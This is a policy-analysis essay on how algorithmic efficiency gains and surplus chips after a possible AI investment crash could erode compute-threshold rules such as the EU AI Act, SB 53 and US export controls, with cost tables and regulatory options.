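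The rise of reinforcement learning may be the best recent example of existing compute producing a burst of progress. Developers had been spending little compute on it compared with pre-training, so once it worked they could scale it up much faster than their total supply of chips was growing, even without idle chips. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion, describes this as a one-time effect that might bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

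### The sudden drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that look more like a jump. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped AI companies could use the measure in shared safety standards.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on code from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

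More chips and better algorithms both reduce loss. The loss curve alone doesn't show how much each contributed, but it gives a rough idea of the combined change. In the usual scaling laws, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks by the same proportion each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor. If loss falls seven times as fast, the yearly growth factor must rise to at least its seventh power. If effective compute for pre-training had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow about 2,200-fold a year, which is hard to believe. If it had been growing 1.5-fold, the new rate would be 17-fold, which is within the 10-fold to 30-fold range estimated for the industry's largest runs. The ratio of seven may therefore be largely due to unusually slow growth before 2026.

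That fits the explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), by another LessWrong writer. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. A company executive described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI may have fixed its pre-training problems, applied the accumulated research and then used a "compute overhang" to do several larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 would have been enough time. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be better than this one.

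If gw is right, the drop came from both better algorithms and more compute, and OpenAI's difficulties had much the same effect as a pause. The cause was internal, as it was in fiber optics. OpenAI's chips were not idle during those two years either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and reasoning models.

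The data have weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the figures are adjusted for that. If newer models were trained on more code, they would do better on this test without necessarily being better at other tasks.

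A jump in loss is also not necessarily a jump in capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the loss figures leave out reinforcement learning.

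The reverse seems to have happened in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, METR found that loss broke from its trend while two capability indexes did not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. OpenAI's data show that a developer can make up for lost time in pre-training within months, but they don't yet show that its models' overall abilities jump when it does.

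### If a crash created the surplus

Idle chips are most likely to become common after a financial crash. Labs would then have less money for AI research, but each dollar would buy more compute.

Suppose a crash halves a lab's compute budget and cuts the rental price of compute by two thirds. The lab can now rent 1.5 times as much compute as before, but if chip orders collapse too, it may get no further increase. If the boom had continued and the lab's compute had grown at the same rate as the world's, 2.6-fold a year, it would have reached 1.5 times its original compute in about five months. After two years it would have had 6.8 times its original compute instead of 1.5 times. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the lab would be working about half as fast after two years as it would have without the crash.

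Not every lab would benefit from lower prices. A company with long contracts would still owe the old price for its chips, and might go bankrupt while its competitors rented the same hardware at a third of the price. University researchers and small companies with steady budgets could triple their compute. They still couldn't train the largest models, but they could test many more ideas, and an AI agent that cost $7,000 a day might cost them $2,300. Companies with plenty of cash could buy whole data centers, much as Google bought fiber after 2001.

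Progress would then depend partly on whether skilled people stayed. Heninger expects investors to leave a disappointing field quickly and perhaps return quickly, but thinks researchers who had moved elsewhere would take longer to win back. Losing them would do less damage if AI systems could do research and somebody kept paying to run them.

When investment returned, developers could combine the surplus chips with the algorithms discovered during the slump. If algorithms had improved 2-fold a year for two years and 40% of the chips were idle at the end, developers could train models with 6.7 times as much effective compute as before the crash without buying new chips. At the pace of the boom, with training compute growing 5-fold a year and algorithms improving 3-fold, they would have gained that much in about eight months. The jump in capabilities would be noticeable, but AI would still be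 more than a year behind where it would have been without the crash, unless AI-driven research had sped up a lot in the meantime.

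## Does surplus compute weaken rules that rely on it?

Better algorithms can make it possible to train a model with a dangerous capability using less compute than a regulatory threshold, even if every chip is in use. Surplus chips instead make it cheaper to train a model above the threshold, where the rule still applies but regulators may have more developers to find and supervise. The fourth premise of the overhang argument, that unused compute weakens rules that rely on compute, is mainly about surplus chips, but better algorithms are probably the larger problem.

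### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose that a capability takes *C* operations to train today and that better algorithms divide this number by *E* each year. After *t* years:

operations needed = *C* ÷ *E*ᵗ

The table applies this to a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today, at two of the rates of progress discussed earlier. It assumes that an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that training runs at 40% of that speed, and that the chip rents for $2.75 an hour, as it did in September 2026.

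| | Today | After four years at 3-fold a year | After four years at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²² |
| H100s needed to finish in a year | 7,900 | 98 | 1 |
| Cost of renting them | $190 million | $2.4 million | $19,000 |

At the slower rate, a project that required a large company becomes feasible for a well-funded university group. At the faster rate, a single chip could do it in under ten months. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible at about that point, when one consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. If we take one H100 running for a year as the limit, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fall to that limit in about 13 years if efficiency doubles each year, 8 years if it triples and 4 years if it grows tenfold.

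These dates are probably too early. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable algorithms help mainly in large training runs. Some of the fastest measured gains also come from training on a stronger model's output, which that model's developer can try to prevent.

A glut would also give small developers a one-time gain. If rents fall by a factor of *R* and efficiency grows by a factor of *E* each year, a developer with a fixed budget can afford a given model log *R* ÷ log *E* years sooner. A two-thirds cut in rents brings the date forward by one year if efficiency triples annually and by about six months if it grows tenfold. Lower rents wouldn't exempt the developer from the rule, because a run of 10²⁶ operations counts the same whether renting the chips costs $190 million or, after the cut, $64 million.

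### The laws at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, both set the threshold at 10²⁶. If a capability takes 10²⁷ operations today and efficiency triples every year, developers will be able to reproduce it below the American threshold in about two years and below the European one in about four. If efficiency grows tenfold every year, they will be able to do so in one year and two years, respectively.

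California counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes toward its threshold, along with the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by moving work from pre-training to later stages. It can still make a model under the threshold more capable by using more compute for each answer, because the law counts only compute used to create or modify the model.

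Most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large" developers, which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* defines as those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same figure. California's duties mostly involve disclosure, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

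The revenue test makes it easier to lower the compute threshold. If California cut the threshold to 10²⁴ operations, the law would cover many universities and small companies but exempt them from most of its duties. However, a developer must exceed both thresholds to be fully covered, so the revenue test can't extend full coverage to a model below the compute threshold. The revenue test also exempts many of the developers that surplus chips would help most. A start-up that bought a bankrupt lab's cluster could train a model far above 10²⁶ operations and face only the lighter duties until it earned $500 million in a year.

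Both the EU and California can update their thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or how many business users it has. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend every year whether and how the legislature should update the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Even if the legislature acted on each recommendation within a year, the threshold could be three to ten times too high by then.

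Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the leading developers should rise about 5-fold a year, along with the largest training runs, while one meant to keep a particular capability under supervision should fall 3-fold a year or faster. A single threshold therefore can't serve both purposes for long. If two such thresholds started at 10²⁶, four years later the first would be at 6 × 10²⁸ and the second at 1.2 × 10²⁴, about 50,000 times lower.

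### Who gets a new capability first

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of such progress. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect lets a given budget buy better performance. This second effect helps all developers, so the companies with the largest budgets can stay ahead while others catch up to their earlier level.

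Pilz and colleagues model how three groups gain AI capabilities as efficiency improves. Large investors reach each new capability first. Companies with moderate budgets reach it later, and eventually individuals do too, but by then the large investors have moved on to capabilities that nobody else can afford. If dangerous capabilities also need high performance, they should appear first at a few companies that governments can identify. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

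The length of that time depends on how much more compute the leaders have. If a developer has a hundredth of the leader's compute and uses the same algorithms, it will match the leader's current model after log 100 ÷ log *E* years. That is about four years if efficiency triples annually and two if it grows tenfold. Governments could use those years to test the leading models and prepare defenses before their capabilities spread.

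A crash could shorten this period. Leading companies have stayed ahead partly by increasing their spending faster than everyone else, and a crash might force them to stop. They also keep their best algorithms secret. Pilz and colleagues note that these algorithms now spread mainly when employees change companies, so layoffs at a struggling lab would spread them faster. If a glut let a smaller developer triple its compute while the leader's stayed the same, the smaller developer's lag would shrink from about four years to three, even without new hires.

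The model also has exceptions that matter more for safety than for competition. Improving some capabilities beyond a certain level isn't useful, so smaller developers can fully catch up. Some dangerous models may never need much compute. The protein-structure model AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a millionth of California's threshold, and Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. And if a company publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train it.

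Being ahead may not help the leaders protect others, either. A more powerful model can find software flaws before a weaker one exploits them, but it may not find a cure for every toxin that a weaker model can design. A rule aimed at frontier models therefore gives governments early warning of a dangerous capability but doesn't stop it from spreading later.

### Where the chips would go after a bust

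After the telecom bust, a few companies acquired most of the long-distance fiber routes and leased them to many others. If AI chips followed the same pattern, regulators could easily find the owners of surplus compute but might not know who was using it.

But buried fiber stays in place when it is sold, while chips can be moved. Durairajan and colleagues' map of the long-haul network would have stayed accurate even if carriers had sold every route the next day. A similar list of chips could be out of date after the first sale. In this respect chips are more like the terminal equipment on old fiber routes, which carriers could resell or move, so the history of who bought the fiber itself is weak evidence about chips.

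Newer chips would probably stay where they are when sold, because they are worth most in a building that already has power and cooling. A buyer would therefore want the whole site, as Anthropic did when it took over all the capacity of Colossus 1. Few companies could afford a site that large, so ownership of the newest surplus chips might become more concentrated, unless creditors broke up the sites to sell them in parts.

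Older chips are more likely to spread. A used A100 sells for less than the cost of housing it for a year, so an owner with no customers has good reason to sell it to anyone. Cao and colleagues built their cluster from 128 used V100s, a chip that sold for $60 in 2026. If such a cluster trained as efficiently as the H100s in the table, it could do about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. That is far below every current threshold, but if the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year, the cluster could train a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today about six years from now, or about three years from now if they fall by a factor of ten each year. The small memory of old chips would make this harder in practice.

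Even if most chips stayed at large sites, the rest might be enough to weaken compute-based rules. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power, but that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs 7,900 H100s for a year, less than 4% of the number at Colossus 1 alone.

Large training runs are at least hard to hide. Finishing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, which would draw about 50 megawatts at Colossus 1's ratio of power to chips. Satellite images and electricity records could help inspectors find a site like that. Surplus chips would be even easier to spot, because a chip five years behind the newest needs about 5.4 times as much power for the same work. But training becomes easier to hide as it gets more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, then after four years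 the same capability would take about 400 H100s and 0.6 megawatts, which many ordinary commercial buildings could supply.

Unused chips in a warehouse draw no power, so inspectors looking for electricity use would not find them. This is one reason to track the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips, for two other reasons: few companies make AI chips, so governments can follow them from the factory, and better distributed training could let many small sites act as one large data center.

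A glut would make monitoring chip factories less useful, since buyers could get chips from each other instead. Inspectors can already visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Checking a chip's location remotely is harder because it requires a new chip with a built-in mechanism or a second processor added to an old one, and either must be secure enough that the owner can't fake the result. A government that waited for secure new chips would miss most of the surplus, which consists of chips that companies have already bought.

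Barnett suggests that governments limit direct chip sales to small buyers, who could rent computing from large cloud companies instead. This would keep the hardware where it is easy to monitor, but make small developers dependent on a few large companies, some of which compete with them. A secondhand market would make the limit hard to enforce, because thousands of businesses could become sellers.

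### Export controls and secondhand chips

The United States already tries to follow chips after their first sale, but only outside the country. On November 15, 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule to stop companies from using data centers in other countries to get around restrictions on shipping chips (BIS 2026). The rule took effect four days later.

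According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, which could do almost 10²⁵ operations in a year.

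This line also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, then about two years from now a customer just under the line will be able to train a model that would take 10²⁶ operations today. Faster chips don't loosen the line, because each one counts for more units.

The November rule would matter a lot in a bust because it covers resale and changes of use. An owner who bought chips for local customers and later wants to rent them to a Chinese company may need a license, even if that owner had nothing to do with the original export. The rule also requires licenses for sales to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand unless the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in the United States. A bankrupt data center in Malaysia would therefore need a license to sell its chips to another Malaysian company. Data centers that already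 provide significant computing to the restricted companies have 90 days to get a license to continue.

The same rule formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. The government had already stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. In May, BIS (2026) issued guidance clarifying that companies with Chinese parents still needed licenses during the interval, wherever those companies were based.

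Selling some chips directly to China has become easier. Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case. Before that, it presumed it would refuse them. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter must certify that US customers won't have to wait longer as a result, that total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of those to US customers, and that the recipient will screen its remote users. An independent US laboratory must also test each shipment. The government still presumes it will refuse applications to sell H200s to China if the chips are already in another country.

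In a glut, exporters would have plenty of unsold chips and could easily show that US customers would not have to wait. But if US companies stopped buying H200s, the cap on Chinese sales would stop rising too. The cap might then become the main obstacle for an exporter hoping to clear its unsold stock in China.

Congress may soon tighten the controls. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed, though Congress had not yet passed the bill. One measure would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell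 chips, which are a generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months.

Another measure, the Chip Security Act, would require owners to show where their chips are. The methods could include inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements potentially infeasible. But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said Nvidia's representatives had put nothing in writing.

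Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic inspections give owners time to prepare and that the deadlines are too long. The version Rehman quotes, which a House committee passed in March, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirements. They would apply to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, which should include used chips, but not to sales inside the United States, where most AI chips are. If an American data center went bankrupt and sold its chips to several American buyers, nobody would have to record where the chips went until a buyer tried to export them.

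### What governments could still undo

Barnett asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI if they one day wanted to. He considers a plan that would ban training runs above a threshold, move all but small clusters into monitored data centers, and let countries check on each other. He lists 15 ways the plan could become harder to carry out and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

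| Reversing it would be | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or heavier use of inference make training compute less important; somebody develops or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases one that can operate on its own |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training improves; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
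| Possible | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; countries refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

Barnett's judgments suggest that algorithmic efficiency gains are a more serious problem than surplus chips. A government can buy back chips or wait for them to fail, but it can't withdraw an algorithm that researchers already know. The two problems also make each other worse, since every improvement in algorithms lets untracked chips train a more capable model.

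Surplus chips would lose commercial value within a few years, but this offers regulators little protection, because someone who wanted a particular dangerous capability and didn't need to make a profit could keep running them.

Governments can respond by lowering the thresholds and combining them with other tests. Barnett agrees that they would have to lower them but thinks this can work only for a limited time. Each cut brings more developers under the rule and smaller clusters under inspection. According to the table above, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ operations would after four years cover projects costing $2.4 million or even $19,000, and inspectors might have to visit many thousands of laboratories and offices.

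Criteria other than compute could delay this. A government could start with the developers whose models score well on tests of dangerous abilities, however little compute they used. It could also focus more on the materials needed to cause harm. Pilz and colleagues, for example, recommend controls on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders. These measures would work even against a model trained on a few old chips. But nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and Barnett wants to prevent the most dangerous models from being trained, because no country can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

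The erosion of thresholds therefore matters more when a government needs more certainty. California wants large companies to publish their safety plans and can tolerate missing a few small developers, but a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe might fail if it missed one. Barnett acknowledges that his measures are less useful to governments that would accept much less assurance.

He also thinks nobody can tell in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, so he recommends acting early. An early step such as a register of large clusters would be cheap and easy to abandon later. Restricting research on better algorithms would sacrifice real benefits, so it would be worth doing only if governments were much surer of the danger.

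### Regulation after a crash

A crash could make these measures easier or harder to pass. AI companies would have less money for lobbying, and politicians might be less afraid of driving away investment. A government that wanted chips in monitored data centers could also buy them for much less than their original price. But other governments could secretly buy cheap chips too. Barnett warns that countries expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips to use after it begins.

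On the other hand, a crash could persuade politicians that AI had never been very important. In *Bubble Politics*, an essay written after GPT-5 came out in 2025, Leicht argues that people who work on AI policy earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than others expected. Opponents could cite heavy investor losses as proof that those predictions had been wrong, even if the technology was still improving. Leicht thinks proposals for rules against catastrophic risks would lose credibility too, since the case for them often depends on very rapid progress.

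Leicht expects AI progress to survive a crash because the leading developers have mostly secured funding for the computing they will need over the next few years. The capabilities that worry regulators would still arrive, perhaps a year or more later than in a continued boom, but fewer politicians would believe the warnings about them.

The public might still want regulation of some kind. Leicht thinks a crash would strengthen populist campaigns against AI and encourage environmentalists, copyright holders and trade unions who had lost earlier political fights. Their main concerns are data centers, creative work and jobs, so the resulting laws might do little about training runs or the resale of chips. The telecom bust is a precedent. In July 2002, about a month after WorldCom revealed a huge accounting fraud, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts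 and auditors but did nothing about the unused fiber.

A crash might also change US foreign policy. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that the United States might impose new export controls to hold back its rivals, and that American AI companies might turn to military contracts for reliable income. The article's premise that language models had stopped improving much turned out to be wrong, but a crash caused by overbuilding could have the same effects. More military work would make international inspections harder to agree on, because governments are especially reluctant to let rivals into military data centers.
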